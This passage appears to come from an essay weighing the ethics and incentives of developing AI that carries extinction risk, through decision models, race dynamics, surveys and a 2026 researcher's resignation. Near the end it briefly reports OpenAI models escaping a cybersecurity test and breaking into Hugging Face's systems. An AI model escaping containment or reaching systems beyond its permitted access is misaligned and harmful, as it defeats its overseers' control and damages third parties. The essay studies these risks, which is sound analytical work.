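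AI development has more trouble meeting this standard, because a few thousand people impose the risk on billions who impose nothing similar in return. Some of those billions may never be able to afford the benefits. A project could come closer to meeting the standard if it shared its benefits widely and gave outsiders some power over how much risk it took. Offering cheap medicine wouldn't be enough by itself, because the developer would still set the terms alone.

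*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of the justification for risky everyday activities. A driver's insurance can pay an injured pedestrian, but nobody can compensate the victims of human extinction afterwards. Paying everyone in advance for a 1% risk, at $10 million a life, would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in total.

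*Imposing Risk* (Oberdiek, 2017) explains why a risk might wrong someone even if it never harms her. As *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* summarises his view, people need enough safe options to plan their own lives, and imposing a risk takes some of those options away. He compares it to laying traps where someone might walk, which limits where she can safely go even if she never steps on one. A reviewer for Jotwell (2013), discussing an earlier version of the argument, objected that this is only a metaphor, because a risk that never causes harm and goes unnoticed doesn't seem to close off any of her options.

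The objection is fair for many small risks. It is weaker for extinction, because nobody can avoid that risk by moving house or changing jobs. But people who stop an AI project might also take away others' options without their consent, such as a treatment that would have given a dying patient another ten years. Consent therefore can't settle the matter unless there is some reason to treat the world without the project as the default. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) offers one version of that idea, in which people who want to build AI with general intelligence bear the burden of proving that they can manage the risks.

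### Whose caution should count

People who agree on the odds and the stakes can still disagree about whether to gamble. Someone who maximises her expected years of life would give up 40 certain years for a chance at 50 years if the risk of immediate death were below 20%. A more cautious person might refuse at 15%. According to the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, both can be rational, because people may give different weight to the worst outcomes.

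Suppose the cautious person treats a chance *p* of surviving as if it were only *p*². The gamble is then worth 50*p*² years to her, and she accepts it only if *p* is above 89%, meaning the risk of death is below 11%. At a risk of 15%, a bold developer could sincerely believe he was helping her, even though she would rationally refuse.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) asks whether someone who chooses for others may use any reasonable attitude to risk, must use one particular attitude, or must follow the attitudes of the people they are choosing for. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) proposes that we should follow the other person's attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume that she is as cautious as a reasonable person can be. This makes sense for a financial adviser who has never met the client. It would also stop a developer from assuming that everyone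 likes risk as much as he does.

But a project that affects everyone can't follow each person's attitude to risk, because people differ and the project either goes ahead or it doesn't. If the most cautious reasonable person decides, she can veto something most people may want. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, suggests using the population's average attitude. Suppose half of humanity weighs survival by its probability, *p*, and the other half by *p*². Averaging the exponents gives *p*¹·⁵, which raises the acceptable risk to about 14%. Under this rule, a project with a 13% risk would go ahead, although half of humanity would rationally refuse to take part.

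Buchak also uses attitudes to risk to decide how to distribute benefits and burdens. She asks what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know who they will turn out to be. This method has trouble distinguishing the two projects at the start of the section. Someone who could turn out to be any living person faces a 1% chance of death from either project, so even extreme caution gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. Extinction looks worse to her only if she considers that she might be a future person. Nebel's objection, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, is that Buchak's method can recommend choices that every rational person affected would reject.

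Both methods need probabilities, and Stefánsson points out that experts' figures for extinction by AI are largely guesses. He mentions a rule that ignores probabilities, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule doesn't settle whether to build dangerous AI, because humanity could also go extinct without it, in a nuclear war for instance, so the worst outcome is about equally bad either way.

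Caution on behalf of future people could make extinction seem less important to prevent. If humanity survives, its future might be wonderful or it might contain enormous suffering, and a very cautious person would give the second possibility extra weight. The philosopher Mogensen rejects this argument's assumption that respecting other people's attitudes to risk requires us to be so cautious when we choose for future generations. We can't ask future people what risks they would accept, and they may never exist to form a view if we choose badly.

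## The case that private and social interests mostly agree

The people who build a dangerous AI would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and they would share in the cures and wealth if things went well. If the danger and benefits fall equally on everyone, a selfish developer should make the same decision about whether to build it as one who considers all 8 billion people.

### Shared dangers and shared benefits

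Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025. (He isn't the Barnett who co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.) He was commenting on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), a post about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the smartest people at nearly everything. Sharpe had described a coordination problem in which everyone may privately think racing to build AGI is madness, but nobody wants to be the one to urge caution.

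Barnett denied that there was such a problem. A factory can pollute a river that only other people use, but extinction would kill an AI company's founders and staff along with everyone else. They also hold billions of dollars of shares that a catastrophe would make worthless. And the main benefits, which he takes to be higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, wouldn't go only to the company that finished first. He thinks companies that press on do so because they believe the risk is lower, or care more about the benefits, than their critics do.

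Suppose a project also brings each person a benefit *b*. As before, *g* is the researcher's private gain, *c* is the expected loss per person and *n* is the number of people. The researcher gains from the project when *b* + *g* > *c*, and the world gains when *nb* + *g* > *nc*. If there is no private gain, both conditions reduce to *b* > *c*, so even a selfish researcher would do what is best for everyone.

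In the job example, *c* was $10 and *g* was $2 million. If the project also brought each person $11 of benefits, the researcher and the world would both gain. With only $9 of benefits each, the world would lose about $8 billion, but she would still take the job. So Barnett's argument works for projects that leave the average person better off, but it doesn't establish whether AI is one of them.

### What a company gains by leading

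The main reply to Barnett, apparently by Carl Shulman, is that a competing company considers only the risk it adds to what its rivals would have caused anyway. But it gets the whole benefit of being ahead, which can be the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy.

Suppose the founder of one of two companies owns shares worth $1 billion and values her life at $100 million. Another year of testing would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% if both companies did it. If she waited alone, the risk would fall only to 9.5%, because her rival would launch anyway. She would also lose $800 million as customers left.

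| | Fall in risk | Value to her of the lower risk | Loss to her rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| She waits alone | 0.5 points | At most $5.5 million | $800 million |
| Both wait | 5 points | $55 million | None |

Her shares do give her a reason to fear a catastrophe, as Barnett says. She would still launch unless her rival waited too.

The reply claims that most company leaders who expect to build superintelligence would want a year or two for safety work near the end if they had no rivals, and that the American and Chinese governments would too. It doesn't claim that companies secretly want to stop for good. Its author opposes a permanent ban, despite putting the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10% or more.

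Barnett conceded that companies would develop AI more slowly without competition, but he doubted that the present pace is much faster than is best for society. Export controls and tariffs slow AI down, and future regulation may too. Politicians get the credit for such measures, while the delay harms the whole world. He also thought that the heads of Google and Microsoft were ordinary executives who want profits, unlike Elon Musk, who may race because he fears what his rivals would do with so much power.

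It is possible that these forces roughly cancel out, but it would be a coincidence, and neither side of the exchange offered any measurements.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* supports the reply with a more formal model, in which firms race to build AGI once a market passes a critical size, even though they expect to lose by achieving it. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise earns its builder 10. Building it is worth −12 on average, so no firm would do it alone. But if a rival is going to build it, a firm can expect −20 if it stays out and −16 if it joins with an even chance of winning, so it joins. Dziuda gives much the same explanation in a Harris School of Public Policy article, saying that firms suffer the catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

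In that example, both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, and neither would start if it trusted the other not to. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks the race between countries may be similar. He imagines a 50% risk of extinction if your country rushes and wins, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if both go slowly. In that last case, the resulting world would be somewhere between one your country leads and one the other leads.

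Suppose you value a world led by your rival half as much as one led by your own country, the world that follows from going slowly halfway between those two, and extinction at zero. Going slowly together is then worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, while rushing alone is worth 0.5. You would rush against a patient rival only if you valued a world it led at less than about a ninth of one you led. But if the rival is rushing, winning is worth 0.5 and letting it win is worth only 0.2, so you would do better to rush too. Both countries would prefer to go slowly together, but they could still end up both rushing.

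Going slowly alone may not be good for the world. In his comments on Sharpe's post, Shulman opposed an early pause by the United States alone, arguing that China would catch up and both countries would have less time for safety when it mattered most. Another reader suggested that a pause might also slow China, since its companies copy American models, or might lead it to relax. Shulman agreed that this could happen but expected the gap to narrow. If he is right, a leader that stays ahead for selfish reasons may be helping everyone, provided it later uses its lead to improve safety.

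### A test of what companies want

Barnett proposed a test of whether companies would all prefer to go slower but are afraid of falling behind. If so, they should be lobbying for international limits on everyone while going as fast as they can in the meantime. In 2025 he knew of no company doing this, which suggested to him that they didn't want to slow down.

This is a sensible test, but silence is weak evidence. The founder in the example would gain $55 million from a joint delay. If a lobbying campaign had a 1% chance of achieving one, it would be worth only $550,000 to her, even though she wanted the delay. On Shulman's account, companies would want limits mainly when they were close to building something very powerful, which few may have expected in 2025.

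A company's support for limits could also give a false impression that its interests match society's. A company in the lead might want rules that stop others from catching up, and one that is behind might want the leader to wait. AI developers called for a joint slowdown in 2026, but a public call commits them to much less than a binding limit would.

### Growth against extinction

Barnett based his argument on a model from Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and adds a 1% risk of extinction. An average American values a year of life at about six times what she consumes in a year. The added risk is therefore as bad for her as losing 6% of her consumption, which is less than the 10% she gains, so she should use the AI.

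As she gets richer, more consumption adds less to her happiness, and her life becomes more valuable compared with what she can buy. Write *v* for the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, *g* for the growth rate and δ for the yearly risk. She should stop when

*v* = *g*/δ,

which here means when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

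| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | To 55 times the present level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, it would cost her the equivalent of 12% of her consumption, and she shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones made up both figures for illustration. But they show how two people who only want what is best for everyone could disagree completely because of one percentage point of risk or a number in a formula for happiness, and on this point the model does support Barnett.

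The risk a person should accept also depends on her income. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her own consumption, so she should accept even the 2% yearly risk for a while. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and should refuse even the 1% risk. The private interests of the rich and the poor therefore conflict, and a rich founder who considered only his own consumption would be among the most cautious people.

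In the model, one planner chooses for a population of identical people, and nobody can gain by overtaking anybody else. The number of people multiplies both the benefit and the loss, so it cancels out of the equation. Because the model contains no companies, it can't show that AI companies have no coordination problem. Jones himself later described the laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma.

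His cautious results also depend on the assumption that AI only makes people richer. With γ at 2 or more, even infinite wealth adds a limited amount to happiness, so it can't justify a large risk of death. Longer lives can justify more risk because they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones found that if AI halved death rates, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4% to 25% or more.

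### Forty years or 1,400

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom considers a much larger increase in lifespan. He supposes that superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, giving everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average, whereas the average person alive today can expect to live about another 40 years.

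If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. That is a startling number, but it depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future, meaning that they care less about later years simply because they are later. At his medium discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth only about 33 years to someone today, and 40 years are worth about 18.

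| If the launch succeeds | Highest acceptable risk | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy becomes 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| The same, and life is twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| Life expectancy becomes 60 years | 33% | 15% |

Caution about risk has a smaller effect. Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining years or immediate death. Bostrom models this by making extra years gradually less valuable, using a typical estimate from health economics. On that estimate, a person would accept at most a 40% risk of death to double her remaining life. Without discounting, she would still accept a risk of up to about 93% to gain the 1,400 years.

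### How long to wait

The choice so far is between launching now and never launching, but most people who want to slow AI down hope to launch it later, when it is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls by the same proportion each year, and the best moment to launch comes when it reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r* + ρ).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, which he sets at 2.5%, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 0.07%, *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, and ρ is the discount rate. If the risk is already below that level, people should launch at once. This rule is nearly the same as the one in the simpler timing model described earlier.

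| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 4 years |

(The fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%.) Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting helps little if progress is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Discounting the future lengthens the wait, because the centuries of life that a successful launch could add count for less, while the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully. But if life after a successful launch would be much better, impatient people want to launch sooner. In the second row, doubling the quality of life after launch removes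 the 2.6-year wait.

The short waits depend heavily on a simplification. Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5% because, if it never changed, it would give a life expectancy of 40 years. But only about 0.8% of the people now alive die each year, and 2.5% is the rate used earlier for a person in her early seventies. If we put 0.8% into his formula, the best wait in the second row, without discounting, grows from eight months to about eleven years, and the acceptable risk falls from 19% to 6%. The wait would be slightly shorter if we allowed for today's population getting older.

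This lends some support to Carlsmith's view, mentioned earlier, that even a selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years.

Bostrom expects researchers to learn the most about safety just after they have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can test the actual system and use it to help with the research. Safety would improve very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then more slowly. So he favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing before its full release, usually for a few months or years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Ideally, the length of the pause would depend on how the system did in safety tests.

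This would suit companies well at first, since it lets them develop their systems quickly. But the pause would come when each had the most to gain by releasing its system before the others. Bostrom notes that a company with a clear lead could use some of it to wait, but that present leads are only a few months.

### The old, the sick and the developers

As in the simpler model, the best date differs between people, because the old and sick are less likely than the young to live until the risk falls. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year and nobody discounts the future. An 85-year-old with a 10% yearly death rate should accept a risk of up to 48%, and a patient with an even chance of dying this year should accept up to 87%. A healthy 25-year-old should accept only about 0.3%, though her limit would rise as she got older.

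People with hard lives should also prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose. With 3% discounting, someone whose life would become longer but no better should accept a 15% risk. If her life would also become ten times as good, she should accept 32%. Bostrom thinks that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner than one that treats everyone's gains equally.

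He considers the objection that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so another thousand years would add little. That view would favour the young and a later launch. He suspects it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, when researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their next year they would trade for excellent health, over two thirds would part with a month or less.

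Private interests differ even if nobody makes money from AI. Young, well-paid researchers should be among the more cautious. But this model also leaves out profit and glory, which Bostrom mentions and sets aside. Suppose launching carries a 30% risk now and would carry a 20% risk in two years, and that people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year until then. Everyone else's chance of reaching the new era is 70% if the developer launches now and 76% if he waits. If waiting means that somebody else wins, launching now is better for him as long as winning would make his later life at least about 9% better.

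Fame and power might do that, but money might not, because if everyone is going to be healthy and rich for 1,400 years, another billion dollars may add little. Bostrom's hopeful picture of the future therefore partly supports Barnett's argument, since the more everyone has, the less a developer gains by being first.

Bostrom also leaves out the impersonal view, which matters more because on that view most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future. One reader of the paper asked what would happen if people gave up just 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's undiscounted model, applied to existing people alone, has them wait nine years and launch at a 32% risk. With the 10% sacrifice, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16%.

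### Bostrom's critics

Much of Bostrom's earlier work argued that future generations matter enormously. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses him of making striking arguments for speed while keeping a disclaimer to retreat to when people object. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish these arguments before addressing the impersonal view, since superintelligence might arrive before he does so.

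Bostrom said that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated truth and is worth working out separately, though he wouldn't argue that it is correct. He added that governments usually take an even narrower view and care little about people in other countries. A critic answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. These examples don't settle how much governments care about future people, but they count against the idea that the public would be indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive benefited from the gamble.

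Another reader noted that, in a footnote, Bostrom says the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The first calculation would then also justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could each get 1,400 years. The reader thought this was obviously monstrous, and that the original gamble was worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be worse than letting a technology develop, even if the numbers were the same.

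Häggström also objects that the model counts years of good life but leaves out what people want. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom could reply that people misjudge their own interests, but Häggström considers that unacceptable paternalism when there is a large chance that everyone dies.

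Several readers objected that superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that a treatment for ageing would change his results. If we expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because the risk of dying during that wait would be about the same as in a wait of less than ten years now. But he gives no probability for such a treatment. He told readers that progress on treating ageing had been slow so far, and that weaker AI might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible.

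The most direct objection to Barnett's argument is that the benefits may not reach everyone. The people who control superintelligence might keep the treatments for themselves, or treat everyone else worse than they do now. Suppose an ordinary person has only a one-in-ten chance of getting the 1,400 years and otherwise lives for the usual 40. Without discounting, she should still accept a risk of up to 77%. With a 3% discount rate, the uncertainty about getting the treatments lowers her limit from 44% to 7%, while a developer who is sure of getting them can still accept 44%.

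## Whether incentives or mistaken beliefs explain risky work

Barnett thinks AI companies continue their work because they see less risk than their critics do, or care more about the benefits. If they have misjudged the risk, better evidence should change their behavior. But if they see the danger and gain by ignoring it, as in Grace's argument about private gain, only a change in their rewards should stop them. A simple test of the two explanations would be to change people's pay or their information and see who leaves.

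The test can easily give the wrong result. Suppose three researchers accept the original job offer, with its extra $2 million and its one-in-a-million risk to everyone. The first knows the risk but cares so little about other people that the risk matters to her only as much as losing $100. The second cares about everyone as much as herself but underestimates the risk, putting the expected loss to the world at $800,000. The third also cares about everyone as much as herself but wrongly thinks her work makes AI safer.

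| | Her extra pay falls to $500,000 | She learns that AI is ten times as dangerous as she thought | She learns how much risk her own job adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares little about others | Stays | Stays | Stays (she already knew) |
| Underestimates the risk | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Thinks she makes AI safer | Stays | Stays | Leaves |

The pay cut makes only the second researcher leave, whose problem was a mistaken belief. The selfish one stays because $500,000 is still far more than $100. General warnings about AI don't persuade the third researcher to leave either, since a greater danger makes her safety work seem more valuable.

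### Optimism, habit and half-belief

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everybody, including its builders. In an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they ask why anyone is trying to build it.

They accept that incentives are part of the answer. A researcher at OpenAI may think that the company will probably destroy the world with or without her, so she might as well have the salary and the status. Elon Musk, who once called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", said in June 2025 that he had held back for years before deciding that it would happen whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. Higher fines or lower salaries would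 do little to deter someone with that kind of curiosity.

Yudkowsky and Soares think most people who do risky work are driven more by optimism than by incentives. Founders of new companies tend to overestimate their chances, and people who have never built a bridge tend to underestimate what could go wrong with one. Some people in 2015 thought it would be very hard to make superintelligence safe, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, none of them founded OpenAI. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which a project that any one of several people could start tends to be started by whoever is most optimistic about it.

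Another part of their explanation is that AI researchers have got used to high risks. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, and added that this left a 75% to 90% chance of everything going fine. Even a 10% chance is 10,000 times the bridge engineers' limit.

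The comparison isn't exact, because engineers calculate their risk from measurements, while AI researchers are mostly guessing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who can't calculate a risk should be more worried about it, since a guess can be too low as well as too high. A developer could also say, as Bostrom does, that AI is more like risky surgery than a bridge, because people also die while they wait. That is an argument for accepting a high risk, but a person may also accept one without any argument, just from having got used to it.

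Their best evidence for habituation comes from anaesthetics. In the 1950s, between one and ten patients in every 10,000 died from anaesthesia, and the rate stayed about the same for more than two decades. Anaesthetists had plenty of research on safety, but they seem to have regarded the remaining deaths as unavoidable. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards and cut the death rate by a factor of about a hundred. The example shows that well-informed professionals can accept a needlessly high risk for a long time, but it doesn't rule out incentives, since fear of lawsuits could have helped change their minds.

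Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many people in AI don't deeply believe their own warnings. They quote someone who, when about to start a leading AI company, said that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. They think a person who really expected his friends and their children to die would not say it so cheerfully. They are also suspicious of engineers who say they must build superintelligence before China does, because nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began, and someone who feared both outcomes would surely at least mention a treaty.

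This is plausible, but calmness is weak evidence of disbelief. A researcher who is convinced that there is a 10% chance of disaster and that she can't change it may also go to work and make jokes. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are guessing about what people are thinking. They also mention a few people who seem to have unusual values rather than mistaken beliefs. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, for example, has asked whether it would really be so bad if AI replaced us.

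### What researchers say about the risk

Surveys can at least show whether researchers think there is a danger. For the 2023 survey described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Each participant received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

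A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 to forecast the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Survey | What respondents estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% |
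| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, from any AI advance in the next 100 years | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

The 10% in the second row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that researchers don't hold these numbers very firmly. In another study, people who first read about rare events such as lightning deaths gave estimates of extinction almost a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this effect is widespread, partly because researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures about the same as or slightly higher than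 those who haven't.

Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 answers to the first question had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, so some people must have given very high numbers.

The 2023 survey is unlikely to have drawn only worried people. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%. So we can't explain dangerous research by saying AI researchers never noticed the danger. But most people who publish at AI conferences don't build the most powerful models, and a researcher who puts the total risk at 5% may think her own work adds nothing to it, or reduces it.

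Neither survey asked people who saw a serious risk why they carried on. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That doesn't answer the question either, since people in a prisoner's dilemma would also favour this.

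### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he gave different explanations for risky work at his two employers. He said staff at OpenAI, where he had worked before, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Nolan reported that he said Anthropic staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly.

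Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He said he was leaving the industry. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before they owned any shares, so he left with no Anthropic shares. He still had shares in OpenAI. The amount he gave up hasn't been disclosed, but it may have been large, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

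Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he also thought Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc sees this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because a company that stops alone leaves the lead to whoever worries least.

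Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, thought developers continue developing AI because of "commercial incentives" and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies that would misuse the technology or build it less safely. He added that many staff desperately want to slow down. He stayed because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely.

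Marks attributed the industry's conduct partly to money and his own to the good he might do. Both explanations could be true, because a safety researcher's job is different from a salesman's. But most of us explain our own conduct more kindly than other people's, and his colleagues in other departments might describe their work just as favorably.

The fear of less responsible rivals could itself be mistaken. If two companies each think the other is less responsible, at least one of them is wrong. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If such fears are mistaken, the race is partly the result of error, and better information about rivals might slow it even if nobody's pay changed.

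Marks also said that more senior employees tend to worry more. If he is right, ignorance is a poor explanation for what the leaders do, because they have the best information. But senior people usually own more shares and have more power to lose, and some may have joined early because they were already worried.

### How much these statements prove

Coxon gave up shares, which is good evidence that he meant his warning, but not that he was right about the danger or about his colleagues' motives. His time at Anthropic was short. Critics put it at six weeks, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). Coxon said he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what the pressure would lead it to do later.

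The replies come from people who chose to speak. Hubinger, Marks and a third researcher, Joe Benton, supported Coxon in public, but colleagues who thought he was exaggerating may have kept quiet. Self-selection can make a large difference. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at the Harvard event gave an average risk of 50.5% before it began, about three times the average among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The same caution applies to the most alarming estimates from insiders. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

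The size of a warning's audience is even weaker evidence that the warning is true. More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days, while a very similar warning from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, reached about 6 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people often adopt a belief just because they keep seeing it, whether or not it is true.

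Some sceptics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon denied his warning was a "marketing stunt", and Coxon was unlikely to be promoting a company he had just accused of irresponsibility. The suspicion is harder to dismiss when the person giving the warning still owns shares. But a company's belief that its product could kill people might just as easily put investors off.

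People who stay also have a reason to believe that staying is right. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a self-described one-sided post, argues that the company's early researchers repeatedly sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for it. People who resign are tempted to believe that leaving was right, because it is pleasant to think they left on principle.

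The summer's accidents are a rough test of whether evidence changes conduct. They had some effect, though people disagreed about what they meant. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Coxon said such incidents helped persuade him to speak out. Security experts quoted in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) mainly saw a faster version of a problem they already knew how to work on. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests, but on 28 August OpenAI began training a much more powerful model. Amodei later said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and called for a slower pace but not a halt.

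### Pay, departures and private beliefs

Researchers could separate these explanations much better if they had confidential data from inside the companies. The most useful survey would be one in which they asked employees how much they think their own work raises or lowers the risk, what would happen if they left, and how much they would earn elsewhere. An employee's estimate of the total risk isn't enough to explain why she stays, as the example of the three imaginary researchers shows.

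The dates when employees receive their shares would also help distinguish incentives from mistaken beliefs. Suppose 1,000 employees at a company privately put the risk of extinction above 10%, and another 1,000 put it below 1%. In a normal month, 1% of each group leaves the industry. In the month after their shares arrive, 5% of the worried group and 2% of the other group leave. The ten extra departures in the less worried group suggest that about ten people in each group were just waiting for the money. The other thirty extra departures in the worried group were probably people who had stayed for the shares in spite of the danger. If both groups left at the same rate, there would be little sign that pay was keeping worried people in dangerous jobs.

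Mills notes that others who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after receiving their shares. They may have been waiting for the money, or it may have taken them years to become worried. Coxon, by contrast, left two months before he would have received his shares, but he is only one person.

A shock like the Hugging Face break-in would allow another comparison if somebody had recorded employees' beliefs beforehand. Beliefs would seem to matter more than money if employees who became more worried left at the same rate regardless of how many unvested shares they had, while the reverse would seem true if only those with few unvested shares left. The comparison would also need to include where they went, because a worried researcher who moves to a rival hasn't stopped doing dangerous work.

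Private decisions might show whether people believe their own estimates. Someone who believes there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years has less reason to save for retirement. Pension records would be hard to interpret, though, because a researcher who expects AI to make everyone rich also has less reason to save.

The hardest possibility to test is that money changes what people believe. Someone whose shares are worth $10 million may sincerely come to think that AI is safe, or that her company is the only one fit to build it. Researchers could check this by comparing people who joined shortly before and shortly after a large rise in the company's value. The two groups would have similar jobs and information, but the first would be much richer. If the richer group gave lower estimates of the risk, incentives would probably be causing some of the mistaken beliefs.

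## Whether developers would accept a joint limit and keep to it

A company that races only because its rivals do has reason to welcome a limit that binds every company. A company that thinks the danger is small has reason to oppose one, since it would give up a lot for very little safety. A company that knows the danger also has reason to oppose a limit if it profits from work whose risk falls mostly on outsiders.

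| Why a company keeps going | Would it stop alone? | Would it accept a binding limit on everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| It fears falling behind | No | Yes |
| It trusts itself more than its rivals | No | Yes, if it could check that they complied |
| It thinks the risk is small | No | No |
| It profits while outsiders bear the risk | No | No, unless the limit also kept out competitors |

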